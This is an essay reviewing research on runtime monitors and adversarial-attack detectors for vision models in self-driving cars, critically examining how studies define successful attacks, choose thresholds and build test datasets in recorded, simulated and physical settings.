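In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) recommend combining an input monitor, which rejects unusual images, with an error monitor, which looks for signs of failure inside the model. Three of them also wrote the 2022 paper that urged researchers to stop scoring monitors on OOD detection, and the new paper still scores every monitor by the model's errors.

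They tested this on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The input monitor checks four simple properties, including brightness and the amount of edges. The figures below are calculated from their results.

| Images | Model wrong | Input monitor rejects | Share of those wrong | Error monitor rejects | Share of those wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 19% | 21% | 11% | 38% |
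| Mild noise | 32% | 99.8% | 32% | 15% | 25% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 82% | 13% | 36% |

On ordinary images, the input monitor did little better than random rejection, while the error monitor was clearly useful. On noisy images, the input monitor rejected almost everything, even though the model was still right on 68% of the mildly noisy ones. The noise seems to have impaired the error monitor as well as the model, since the monitor did worse than random rejection on the noisy images, flagging correct outputs more often than chance would predict.

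Dario and colleagues class attacks as a problem for the error monitor, because a faint perturbation leaves an image looking ordinary. They did not test any attacks, and the results with noise give reason to doubt that the error monitor would work on them. They also define errors strictly, counting the model's box as correct only if its overlap with the true box (the shared area divided by the combined area) is at least 70%, while many studies require only 50%. A looser rule would count some of these errors as correct.

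Other studies confirm that a method designed for one target can do badly on the other. Shin and Kim's *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) reports that detectors designed for OOD images are worse at predicting a model's errors than the model's confidence in its top class. Attacks could reverse that result, because an attacker can choose how confident the wrong output is, for example with the κ setting of CW. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) set seven detectors to reject 75% of images from unfamiliar classes and found that they also rejected many altered images that the model had classified correctly.

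In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues defend asking where an image comes from, but argue that a classifier's features and confidence can't reveal this. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs from its internal features. The AUROC was only 53.7%, because training had not required the classifier to tell dogs from cats. This supports using separate tools to detect where an image comes from and whether the model is wrong.

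Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept an output only if it passes two thresholds, one for how familiar the image is and one for how confident the model is. In one test, with thresholds chosen on a different set of unfamiliar images, using both gave an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.4% for confidence alone and 24.9% for familiarity alone. Their metric counts every accepted unfamiliar image as an error, which makes sense for unfamiliar classes, where the model has no correct answer. The metric would have to change for attacks, because an attacked image of a truck still shows a truck, and the model can still label it correctly.

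Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, propose a compromise designed for attacks, in which the penalty for rejecting an attacked image is high for small changes and falls as the changes grow. They note that studies usually apply no penalty, which favors detectors that reject slightly altered images the model could classify correctly. In the example, the penalty for rejecting each of the 300 correct outputs on attacked images would depend on how much the attack had altered the image.

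## Recorded road images with digital attacks

Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers, which give one answer per image. The vision models in a car often do more. A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel. An object-finding model draws a labelled box around each vehicle or pedestrian, and a steering model turns a camera frame directly into a steering angle. Researchers have tested attack detectors for all of these models on recorded road images, mixing the originals with digitally attacked versions. The method is the same as before, but deciding which attacks succeeded is harder.

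### When an attack partly succeeds

Segmentation models make mistakes on almost every image. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, tested four models on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from German cities, and found that they mislabelled 4% to 7% of the pixels in clean images. In an image of 512 by 1,024 pixels, a 5% error rate means about 26,000 wrong pixels. If any wrong pixel made an attack successful, nearly every attack would succeed, even one that left the image unchanged.

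Researchers report the share of pixels that the model mislabels, but this can be misleading. Some attacks try to make the model output the label map of a different street. Both streets have road at the bottom and sky at the top, so even an attack that works well may cause the model to mislabel only about half the pixels. An attack that erases every pedestrian from the label map changes far fewer pixels and could be much more dangerous.

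The attacker may also change one part of the image to affect another. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, describe such attacks with two masks. The perturbation mask M is 1 for pixels that the attacker may change and 0 elsewhere, so that

x' = x + M ⊙ δ

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The fooling mask F is 1 for pixels that the attacker wants the model to mislabel. The attack is indirect if the two masks do not overlap.

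In one test, the attacker could change only pixels at least 100 pixels away from any moving object, such as a car. PSANet, a model that uses information from the whole image to label each pixel, still gave 65% of the targeted pixels the label the attacker chose. The attack had no effect on FCN, an older model that relies more on nearby pixels. Using the whole image makes PSANet more accurate on clean images, but it also lets distant changes affect its labels.

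The usual score for object detection models is mean average precision (mAP), which combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes into one number for a whole set of images. mAP shows how much damage an attack does overall, but not which images the attack succeeded on.

Other models output a number, such as the distance to the car ahead. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the distance estimates of OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, by altering the part of each video frame showing the car ahead. Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack, changed the estimate by 34 metres on average when the car was within 20 metres. Since a distance can't be negative, the model must have greatly overestimated it. Beyond 20 metres, the average error was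 only about 8 metres. A tester has to decide how large an error counts as a successful attack, and that threshold should probably depend on the distance and the speed.

The same study attacked a model that detects stop signs. The model's mAP was 95% under Auto-PGD and 70% under random noise. This suggests that the attack was badly set up for the task, unless the noise was much larger than the attack's changes. In a mixed dataset built with this attack, most of the attacked images would be failed attacks.

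### Traffic signs

Traffic-sign recognition is the closest of these tasks to ordinary classification, because each image shows one sign and has one correct answer. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested three runtime monitors on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The target model was LeNet, a small, old-fashioned network, and the attack was FGSM.

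The first monitor, ALOOC, tries to redraw the image and flags it if the copy is poor. The second, Outside-the-Box, looks for unusual activity inside the target model, and the third, ODIN, uses the model's confidence. Ferreira and colleagues chose all the settings without using attacked images. These are the published results:

| Monitor | MCC | Precision | Recall (TPR) | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
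| ALOOC | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Outside-the-Box | −0.01 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ODIN | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

MCCs this close to 0 mean the monitors were nearly useless at these thresholds. They did worse on CIFAR-10, with MCCs of −0.23, −0.13 and 0.06.

The share of images that were attacked can also be estimated from the table. Outside-the-Box flagged almost every image, so its precision should equal that share, about 31%. The other two rows imply almost the same share, 30% and 33%. But Ferreira and colleagues write that they altered the entire collection and kept 20% of the images unaltered, which would mean that about 83% of the test images were attacked.

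One possible explanation is that the published tables have the clean and attacked classes reversed. On CIFAR-10, ODIN's miss rate is 81% for FGSM, rotation, snow and fog, while its false-positive rate varies between 8% and 32%. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate should vary and the false-positive rate should stay the same, because only the altered images differ between these tests. If the classes are reversed, 31% of the images were clean and 69% were attacked. The conclusion about the monitors would still hold, because swapping the classes can change the sign of an MCC but not its size.

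ODIN's threshold may partly explain its low MCC. The tested version compresses the model's confidence so strongly that, with 43 classes, nearly all the values lie close to 1/43, or 0.0233. The threshold was 0.0237, so a tiny shift could have switched ODIN from flagging almost every image to flagging almost none. The study did not include an AUROC, which would have shown whether ODIN ranked the images better than its MCC suggests.

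### Street scenes

Segmentation gives a detector more information, because it can check whether the whole label map makes sense. *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (Lis, Nakka and colleagues, 2019) uses a second network to generate a street scene from the target model's label map. The generated scene resembles the camera image if the labels are right, but not if an attack has changed the road's label to sky. The detector measures how much the edges in the two images differ, and a simple classifier trained on clean and attacked images flags suspicious differences.

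Lis and colleagues attacked 500 images from Cityscapes and 1,000 from BDD100K, a more varied American collection, and paired each clean image with its attacked version. They trained the classifier on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest. Its AUROC was 98% to 100% on Cityscapes and 90% to 100% on BDD100K. Spatial consistency, an older method, did about as well. It runs the target model on 50 pairs of overlapping patches and checks whether the labels agree in the overlap.

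The attacks in this test were easy to notice in the label map. One kind gave every pixel the same class, and the other replaced each class with a different one throughout the image. An attacker could cause a crash with a much smaller change, such as erasing one pedestrian from the map.

Later the same year, Nakka and Salzmann tested both detectors and a new one of their own on smaller attacks. The table gives the range of AUROCs, in percent, across four segmentation models on Cityscapes.

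| Pixels the attacker could change | Intended effect | Pixels mislabelled | Spatial consistency | Redrawing | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | change all labels | 82–92% | 89–100 | 100 | 94–100 |
| One fixed patch | change all labels | 4–60% | 65–71 | 63–100 | 92–100 |
| All fixed objects, such as road and buildings | hide moving objects | 12–14% | 57–61 | 69–76 | 90–100 |
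| A few patches on fixed objects | hide moving objects | 2–43% | 50–59 | 65–82 | 87–100 |

Spatial consistency fell from near-perfect detection to little better than guessing. The redrawing method declined less, but it also did poorly when most of the label map stayed correct, because the redrawn image still looked like the photograph.

The redrawing method's performance often depended on how much of the label map changed, rather than on the size of the altered area. The fixed patch made PSANet mislabel 60% of the pixels, and the method detected every attack. On the other three models, the patch affected only 4% to 11% of the pixels, and the AUROC was between 63% and 70%. The last row was an exception, with an AUROC of only 68% even though the attack made one model mislabel 43% of the pixels.

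The new detector applies Lee and colleagues' measure of unusual internal activity at every position in the image. It did much better on the small attacks. However, it trains on attacked images, and the original version sometimes failed without tuning for each attack, so these results may not hold for new attacks.

Nakka and Salzmann also tried to find the mislabelled pixels, which can differ from the altered ones because an indirect attack hides a car without changing its pixels. The AUROC for this task ranged from 67% to 98%. The attacks on moving objects used only images in which vehicles covered at least 8% of the picture, so the results provide little evidence about attacks that hide a distant cyclist or child.

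### Using the model's uncertainty

Maag and Fischer's detector uses only the target model's output. For every pixel, it calculates the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes:

E = −(1 / log C) Σ p log p

C is the number of classes. With three classes and probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.36. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The detector averages the entropy and two similar measures over the image, then adds the average probability of each class.

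The simplest version flags an image if its average entropy is too high. The second, a one-class SVM, learns what clean images look like. The third uses cross-attack training, in which it learns from clean images and one kind of attack and is then tested on other kinds.

Maag and Fischer published detailed detection rates for Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. The last three columns show the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5%.

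| Attack | Pixels mislabelled | Average entropy | One-class SVM | Cross-attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 4/255 | 18% | 19% | 21% | 27% |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 17% | 24% | 27% | 32% |
| BIM, 8/255 | 75% | 6% | 6% | 69% |
| BIM, 16/255 | 81% | 13% | 27% | 74% |
| Targeted BIM, 8/255 | 83% | 91% | 91% | 100% |
| Label map of another image | 63% | 77% | 80% | 85% |

A more damaging attack was not always easier to detect. BIM with a budget of 8/255 corrupted three-quarters of the label map, but the two detectors not trained on attacks caught only 6% of these images, barely more than random flagging would. The attack made the target model divide the image into a few large areas and label each one wrongly with high confidence. The targeted version, which pushed each pixel towards its least likely class, made the model's predictions very uncertain and was easy to detect.

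Cross-attack training helped with every attack in the table. But even the best detector missed about two-thirds of the FGSM images at 16/255, despite an AUROC of 77%.

Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, extended the tests on Cityscapes to five segmentation models and more attacks. They trained the cross-attack detector on targeted FGSM images with a budget of only 2/255, expecting that training on a weak attack would help it detect subtle ones. The detector worked well for the two transformer-based models. For DDRNet, one of the older designs, the detectors trained only on clean images did better.

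Maag and colleagues report an average accuracy of 89.36% across attacks and models. For each result, however, they tried 40 thresholds and kept the best, which requires knowing the attack. Even with those thresholds, a detector with equal error rates on clean and attacked images would flag about 11% of clean frames, far too many for a car.

Attacks that erased only cars or pedestrians were surprisingly easy to detect, with an AUROC between 80% and 100% for the DeepLabv3+ model. This seems to contradict Nakka and Salzmann's results for small attacks, but their attacks could change only fixed objects or a few patches. At least one of the erasing attacks in the 2024 study added noise to the whole image, which may have made the model's predictions less certain even where the labels stayed the same.

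In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (2026), Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues write that the cross-attack detector works well on FGSM and related attacks but generalizes poorly to a different family of attacks by Metzen and colleagues. That family includes an erasing attack on which Maag and Fischer had reported accuracy of up to 97%. The choice of target model may explain the disagreement, because Görnhardt and colleagues mostly used a small transformer, and the 2024 study had already found attacks on transformers harder to detect.

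### Steering

A steering model has no classes, so the tester needs another way to define a successful attack. In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested three steering models on Udacity's recordings from a car's front camera. The models output a steering value between −1 and 1, and an attack counted as successful if it changed that value by more than 0.3, about three times the models' typical error on clean frames.

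Whether an attack counts as successful can depend on the exact cut-off. On one example frame, a model's output was −0.04 before the attacks. The weakest attack, an iterative version of FGSM, moved it only to 0.03 and failed. Another moved it to 0.27, a change of 0.309, which was just enough. With a cut-off of 0.31, that attack would have failed too. The definition also compares the attacked output with the original output rather than the correct angle, so an attack could in principle succeed by correcting the model's mistake.

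Four of the five attacks succeeded on more than 90% of frames. The fifth, iterative FGSM, succeeded on between 16% and 59%, depending on the model. Images made to fool one steering model rarely fooled another. The average success rate was about 4%, far below the rate for Steinberg and Munro's classifiers, although one combination reached 30%. A mixed dataset made for one steering model may therefore contain almost no successful attacks on another.

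Deng and colleagues tried two detection methods, the first of which was feature squeezing. They adapted it by comparing the steering values for the original and squeezed frames. A threshold of 0.01 caught nearly every attack but flagged 40% of clean frames, while 0.05 caught 78% of attacks and flagged 5% of clean frames. They chose 0.05 after comparing four thresholds on these results, so the rates are probably a little optimistic.

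The second method monitored the car's graphics processor instead of the images. It assumes that an attacker has installed malware that alters frames inside the car. Two of the attacks calculate a new perturbation for every frame, which raised processor use by 17 to 36 percentage points. One of them added at least a tenth of a second per frame, so it could not keep up with 20 frames a second. Two other attacks calculate a single universal perturbation and add it to every frame, which had almost no effect on processor use. An ordinary mixed dataset cannot test this kind of detector, because an image file does not record what the car's computer was doing.

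None of the attacks was designed to evade feature squeezing. Deng and colleagues knew of an attack that could, but left it out because it took 20 to 30 seconds to alter a single handwritten digit, which seemed too slow for a moving car. Their own universal attacks weaken this argument, since an attacker might be able to calculate in advance a perturbation that also evades the detector.

### Detectors from 2026

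Recent work uses newer target models and often avoids training the detector on attacked images. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, run two models on each frame. One draws boxes around objects, and the other also traces their outlines. The detector counts the objects on which both models agree about the class and, approximately, the position. If the models find N₁ and N₂ objects and agree on A of them, the consistency score works out as

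C = 2A / (N₁ + N₂)

Suppose one model finds ten objects, the other finds eight, and they agree on seven. The score is 14/18, or 0.78. If an attack makes the first model report 30 objects, and only three match the other model's eight, the score falls to 6/38, or 0.16. The detector flags images that score below a threshold.

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 clean BDD100K images separately through each of 11 models, using 40 steps of PGD. They then tested all 30 possible pairs of models. Every pair had an AUROC above 85%, most were above 95%, and the best reached 99.9%.

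The method worked even when an attack on one model also damaged the other. In one pair with similar designs, the attack reduced the first model's mAP from 30.2 to 0.18 and the second's from 19.8 to 1.5. The two models still disagreed because they made different errors. For example, the first falsely detected many more riders and motorcycles.

These attacks were large and disruptive, with a budget of 16/255, twice the common choice. A selective attack could be much harder to detect. If both models find the same ten objects and an attack then hides one pedestrian from the first model, the score is 18/19, or 0.95. That is well above 0.75, which Chen and colleagues mention as an example of a threshold high enough to cause false alarms on clean images, so the detector would probably miss the attack. An attacker who knew about the detector could also try to fool both models in the same way. Each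 of the published attacks targeted only one model.

Görnhardt and colleagues build the consistency check into a single model. Their model predicts a string of bits instead of one output per class, and each class has its own codeword. Any two codewords differ in half their bits. With four classes, the codewords could be 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001. An output of 1010 then clearly identifies one class, but 1000 matches no codeword and is one bit away from three of them.

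The decoder finds the class probabilities that best fit the output. For 1000, the best fit assigns one-third to each of the three nearby classes but still leaves an error. Clean images produce such errors too, especially where the model is unsure. The most refined version of the detector therefore learns from clean images how large the error usually is at each level of confidence. It sets a limit that about 85% of clean pixels stay below, then measures what share of an image's pixels exceed it.

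Görnhardt and colleagues report state-of-the-art attack detection with a single run of the model and no attacked images in training. They tested segmentation on Cityscapes and BDD100K and object detection on Pascal VOC, so only the segmentation tests concern road images. The method requires retraining the target model with a different output layer, which a developer couldn't do with a model supplied by someone else.

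*EGRNet* (2026) presents another segmentation model with a built-in detector, which uses the activity in the model's middle layers. The test used nine attacks on Cityscapes validation images, including FGSM, a visible patch, and an attack that shifts pixels. This is a wider range than in most driving studies, but all the test images came from a single collection, recorded by day in good weather.

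Success is even harder to define for the newer driving models that are vision-language models, which describe the scene or recommend a manoeuvre in words. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts an attack as successful if it lowers the evaluation score of the model's answer or leads to behaviour likely to cause an accident. Under the first definition, an attacked image's label depends on how the answer is scored, so a slightly less complete description of a junction could count as a success even if the recommended manoeuvre stayed the same.

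*NutVLM* (2026) combines a detector for such models with a defence that adjusts the text instructions. It covers patches and faint changes to the whole image, and assumes that the attacker does not alter the text. Because the defence acts on the detector's output, a full test has to measure both the detection rates and the driving answers after correction. If the detector flags a clean frame by mistake, the answer might still be good, or the correction might make it worse.

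### Time, other sensors and consequences

Most of these experiments evaluate each frame separately, but a car receives a continuous stream. One of the attacks in the OpenPilot study, CAP-Attack, carries its patch over from one frame to the next and adjusts it as the car ahead moves. A set of unrelated photographs cannot show whether a detector would detect such an attack over several seconds. Cityscapes and BDD100K also supply the clean images, which limits what researchers can learn about false alarms. For example, the 500 Cityscapes validation images come from only three towns.

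Related datasets have similar gaps. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 16 collections of road images with unusual objects, such as animals or lost cargo. Only five contained sequences of frames, and only six included laser scans or depth measurements. None was designed to test attack detectors, but the survey shows how rarely researchers had recorded the data such tests would need. For example, a laser scanner might still register a pedestrian whom a digital attack had erased from the camera image, and a detector could use the disagreement as a warning. Testing that idea requires matched recordings from both sensors.

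Recorded images also don't change in response to the model's steering. If the model turns too far in one frame, the next frame still shows the road from the recording car's position. In a real drive, the car would have moved, and the model might correct the error or make it worse. Whether a missed attack leads to a crash also depends on speed, braking and other traffic. Testing this requires a closed loop, in which the model's outputs move the car and change what its camera records next. *AD²* (2026), which tests a detector this way in a simulator, describes closed-loop testing as still rare in research on attacks against self-driving cars.

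## Driving tests in simulators and on vehicles

In a simulator, a car can crash as often as a test requires, and the software that attacks a frame can also label it correctly. Real cameras and vehicles show effects that a simulation may leave out, but it is harder to tell which of their frames an attack reached.

### A perfect score in the simulator

*AD²* used the CARLA simulator for two experiments. In the first, the researchers attacked the cameras of two driving models and measured how well the models drove. In the second, they tested a detector on images recorded from the simulator. The detector never slowed or stopped the car, so only the first experiment was a closed-loop test.

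Both experiments used the same three attacks:

- Acoustic blur imitates an attack in which sound waves disturb the motion sensors of a camera's image stabiliser. The researchers applied a blur filter to the images.
- Ghost objects are small digital changes that make a vision model report objects that aren't there.
- Electromagnetic interference imitates a radio signal that disturbs the link between the image sensor and the processor. The researchers used software to add the coloured strips that such a signal causes.

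The detector receives images from the left, centre and right cameras at two successive moments. A small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One module then compares the three overlapping views, another compares the two moments, and a final layer classifies the input as benign or as one of the three attacks.

To build the dataset, the researchers recorded drives at 20 frames a second and took one pair of successive frames every second. In each pair, they attacked one frame, both or neither. The later frame determines the label, so a pair with an attacked frame followed by a clean one is labeled benign. The training and test pairs come from different routes.

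| | Benign | Blur | Ghost objects | Interference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 4,484 | 2,242 | 2,242 | 2,242 | 11,210 |
| Test pairs | 1,780 | 890 | 890 | 890 | 4,450 |

The test set may contain ten pairs of frames from each recorded moment. One pair would have no attack, and each of the three attacks would supply three more, with the earlier frame, the later frame or both attacked. Four of the ten pairs would be benign, and 445 moments would give exactly the test set in the table. If so, the test covers about seven and a half minutes of driving on one route.

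The detector classified every test pair correctly. The next table shows the share of each class that it and four other methods labelled correctly.

| Method | Accuracy | Benign | Blur | Ghost objects | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel PCA, version 1 | 40.2% | 0.7% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Kernel PCA, version 2 | 40.0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Sharpness measure | 58.5% | 89.8% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
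| CyberDet | 98.1% | 97.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| *AD²* | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kernel PCA learns the usual patterns in clean images, without training on attacks, and looks for departures from them. Its accuracy was 40%, which a method could match by calling every pair benign. It recognised the blurred pairs but called almost everything else interference, so its perfect score on interference is not evidence that it can detect interference.

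CyberDet and the new detector were both trained on labelled attacks. The new detector is only slightly more accurate than CyberDet, but it has about a twentieth as many parameters and takes 0.16 milliseconds per decision instead of 0.26.

### What the perfect score does not test

The same three attacks appear in training and testing, probably produced by the same software. The score therefore measures how well the detector recognises known attacks on a new route. It does not measure how well the detector would recognise other attacks, or real interference that looks different from the simulated strips.

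The detector is designed to notice when successive frames are inconsistent, which might help with new attacks, but the labels make inconsistency a poor clue. If the dataset follows the recipe above, half of the pairs with one attacked frame are labelled benign and half are labelled attacked. A detector using only whether the two frames matched could classify at most 60% of pairs correctly, no better than calling every pair attacked. To get a perfect score, the detector had to learn what the attacks look like, and what it learned may not carry over to a different attack.

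The number of false alarms on ordinary drives is also uncertain. Almost every pair of frames in ordinary driving is clean, but under the same recipe only 445 test pairs contain two clean frames. Finding no false alarms among 445 pairs is compatible with a true FPR of 0.7%, which would mean hundreds of false alarms an hour. The detector might also mistake harmless faults for attacks, since a dirty lens or a vibrating camera can blur an image as an attack can.

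The attacker in these tests does not know about the detector. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that an informed attack would be hard to carry out, because it would need very precise patterns of sound or radio waves, which background noise would disturb. This argument is reasonable for the blur and the interference, but it doesn't apply to the ghost objects. That attack already assumes an attacker who can set individual pixel values, and such an attacker could also try to optimise them against the detector.

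### Frame labels and driving scores

The first experiment shows how loosely the label "attacked" is connected to what happens on the road. The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction:

| Infraction | Score multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.5 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.6 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 |
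| Running a red light | 0.7 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.8 |

A car that finishes the route but hits two other vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 36.

The researchers tested two driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a busy route of 1,130 metres. Both models also use a laser scanner, which the attacks did not alter. Interfuser has a safety controller that overrides risky decisions. The table shows the driving scores for some of the attacks. Its ghost objects have a budget of 8, presumably out of 255, and its interference is the strongest of three levels.

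| Attack | Frames attacked | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | all | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Blur | every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur | every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Ghost objects | all | 5.4 | 50 |
| Ghost objects | every 4th | 21.6 | 35 |
| Ghost objects | every 11th | 60 | 42 |
| Interference | all | 0.26 | 60 |
| Interference | every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
| Interference | every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

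Under continuous blur, Transfuser completed 65% of the route, with 11 collisions and three red-light violations. Its driving score was almost as low under continuous interference, where the car got stuck after about three metres without committing any infractions. A low driving score can therefore result from dangerous driving or from covering very little of the route.

Transfuser finished the route with a perfect score when the interference affected every fourth frame. In a mixed dataset, those frames would still count as attacked and a detector would score higher for flagging them, although the alarms would have been unnecessary on this drive.

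This attack can still do harm, however. The same interference on every 11th frame, which affects fewer images, cut Transfuser's score to 21.6. The pattern was reversed for Interfuser. The researchers suggest that the effect depends on whether the coloured strips cover something important.

Chance probably affects the results as well. A slight change in steering can change how surrounding traffic behaves, and the tables appear to report one drive per setting. Interfuser scored only 74 without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but it scored 100 in three of its nine interference tests. These scores are weak evidence that interference improves driving. Finding out which attacks are dangerous would take many drives at each setting, including many without an attack.

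### Alarms on drives that end safely

In an earlier CARLA study, *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) recorded both the detector's alarms and the outcome of each attacked drive. The attack paints two black lines on the road to lead a car off course at a right-hand corner. The driving model turns camera images directly into steering, acceleration and braking.

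The detector compares each new image with reference images from ordinary drives. It calculates the share of reference images that are at least as unusual as the new one, and raises an alarm when several shares in a row are very small. One version calculates these shares from successive frames, while another creates several variations of each frame and stores earlier results.

The detector was fitted to 633 images from drives without an attack, then tested on 105 drives with the lines in different positions and at different angles. It raised an alarm in all 105 drives, 69 of which ended in a crash.

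The detector raised an alarm on every drive, and 69 of the drives ended in a crash. The other 36 alarms are correct if the detector is meant to detect attacks, but if it is meant to predict crashes, only 66% of its alarms are right. The alarms therefore gave no information about which drives would end in a crash, and Cai and Koutsoukos leave open whether the images alone could reveal that. Stopping the car at every alarm might still have prevented the 69 crashes, with 36 unnecessary stops, which seems a worthwhile trade.

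The detector probably responded to the lines because they were new on the road. It doesn't examine how the driving model reacts to them, so it has little basis for separating the 69 drives from the 36.

Cai and Koutsoukos did not report any drives without painted lines in this test, and a detector that always raised an alarm would also have scored 105 out of 105. Drives with harmless markings, such as tyre marks or repaired cracks, would be an especially useful comparison. If those also set off the alarm, the stops in the 36 safe drives would be harder to justify on security grounds, because drivers could expect similar stops every day.

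An alarm also has to come early enough to help. Cai and Koutsoukos measured the delay in a separate test without attacks, in which a car approached a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h while simulated rain grew heavier. Drives were labelled by whether the rain stayed within the range used for training, as it did in 108 drives, or exceeded it, as it did in 92. With the best settings, the detector flagged all 92 and none of the 108. On average, the alarm came 0.7 to 1 second after the rain left the training range, enough time for a car at 95 km/h to travel 18 to 26 metres. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds with a search that may have used the same drives, so the results could be somewhat optimistic.

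### Radio interference on a real camera

In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) produced coloured strips with a radio transmitter instead of software. The transmitter disturbed the cable between a small camera and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. They controlled the transmitter, so they knew when an attack was under way.

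The detector checks only the image sensor's covered pixels, which never receive light, so it doesn't examine the scene. Many sensors have some of these pixels, and the camera uses them to measure what black should look like. Their values travel along the same cable as those of the uncovered pixels, so interference tends to disturb both. The detector raises an alarm if a covered pixel is brighter than ordinary sensor noise would make it.

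Let N(x) be the probability that noise leaves a covered pixel at or below x, θ the alarm threshold, and δ the amount by which the attack raises the pixel. If the noise in different rows is independent, the chance that an attack on r rows escapes detection is

N(θ − δ)^r

If each attacked row has a 90% chance of staying below the threshold, an attack on 100 rows escapes detection only about 0.003% of the time.

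Checking many rows also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a clean row exceeds the threshold once in 1,000 times. If one such row raises an alarm, a clean image with 1,000 rows will cause a false alarm 63% of the time. The threshold for each row therefore has to be very high, which makes weak attacks easier to miss.

The detector's best AUROC was 99.6%. Its best equal error rate, where the share of attacks it misses equals the share of clean images it falsely flags, was 2.7%. The attacks were real, but the antenna was only 5 to 20 centimetres from the equipment. Someone attacking a passing car would have to be much further away, which gives some support to the argument in *AD²* that precise interference is difficult. This detector can't be tested on ordinary image files, because they don't contain the covered pixels.

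### A blinded depth camera

Abrar and Hariri (2023), in *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, used a laser to blind the depth camera of a 2.7-kilogram model car, which relied on that camera to brake for obstacles. A timer recorded 1 when the laser was on and 0 when it was off. They matched this record with the car's own data and removed entries where the timing did not agree. "Attacked" therefore means that the laser was on, even if the beam did not affect the camera.

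The published dataset has 45,001 normal entries and 43,975 attack entries. Each lists readings such as the car's speed, steering angle and distance to an obstacle, but includes no images, so a detector has to recognise the attack from its effects on the car. This may be impossible on an empty stretch of track, where a car with a blinded camera could behave just like a car with a working one.

The best of seven standard classifiers was 83.8% accurate. It caught 89.4% of the attack entries, and its precision of 80.1% implies that it flagged about 22% of the normal ones. Even these results may be too optimistic. Abrar and Hariri divided individual entries between the training and test sets, so readings taken moments apart on the same drive could have ended up in both. The normal drives also included following a moving obstacle, which they do not mention when describing the attacked drives, so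 a classifier could have learned to recognise that manoeuvre instead of the attack.

Abrar and Hariri then adjusted the threshold and reported a false positive rate of 3.98% with no missed attacks. A new threshold alone can't explain why both kinds of error fell. The test set for this result also had 3,893 normal entries and 13,902 attack entries, although they say each test set kept the full dataset's nearly equal balance. The accuracy of 83.8% is probably a better guide to the detector's performance.

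Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe how the car could switch from its main software module to a trusted backup after an alarm. The harm from a false alarm would then depend on how well the backup drives. If the car switched to the backup for every flagged reading, an FPR of 22% would put the backup in control for more than a fifth of normal driving.

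### Printed patches and projected lines

To get a clean version of a scene with a printed patch, researchers have to film it again without the patch. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) did this with a patch on a sheet of A4 paper, attached to a pedestrian's chest. A phone inside a car filmed the pedestrian at about 7 km/h. The baseline recording used the same car, phone and pedestrian, but the researchers note that controlling every condition outdoors is difficult.

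That study tested the attack rather than a detector, and measured the longest time for which the vision model missed the pedestrian. The same measure would suit a detector test, since one missed frame matters much less than several seconds of them. *AdROD* (2026), which presents an object-finding model designed to withstand attacks, similarly cites earlier evidence that a car breaks a traffic rule only if it misses a stop sign over several frames. Its own trials included a printed patch on a stop sign on a private road, and a recording at 20 km/h and 10 frames a second, in which the car moved about 56 centimetres between frames.

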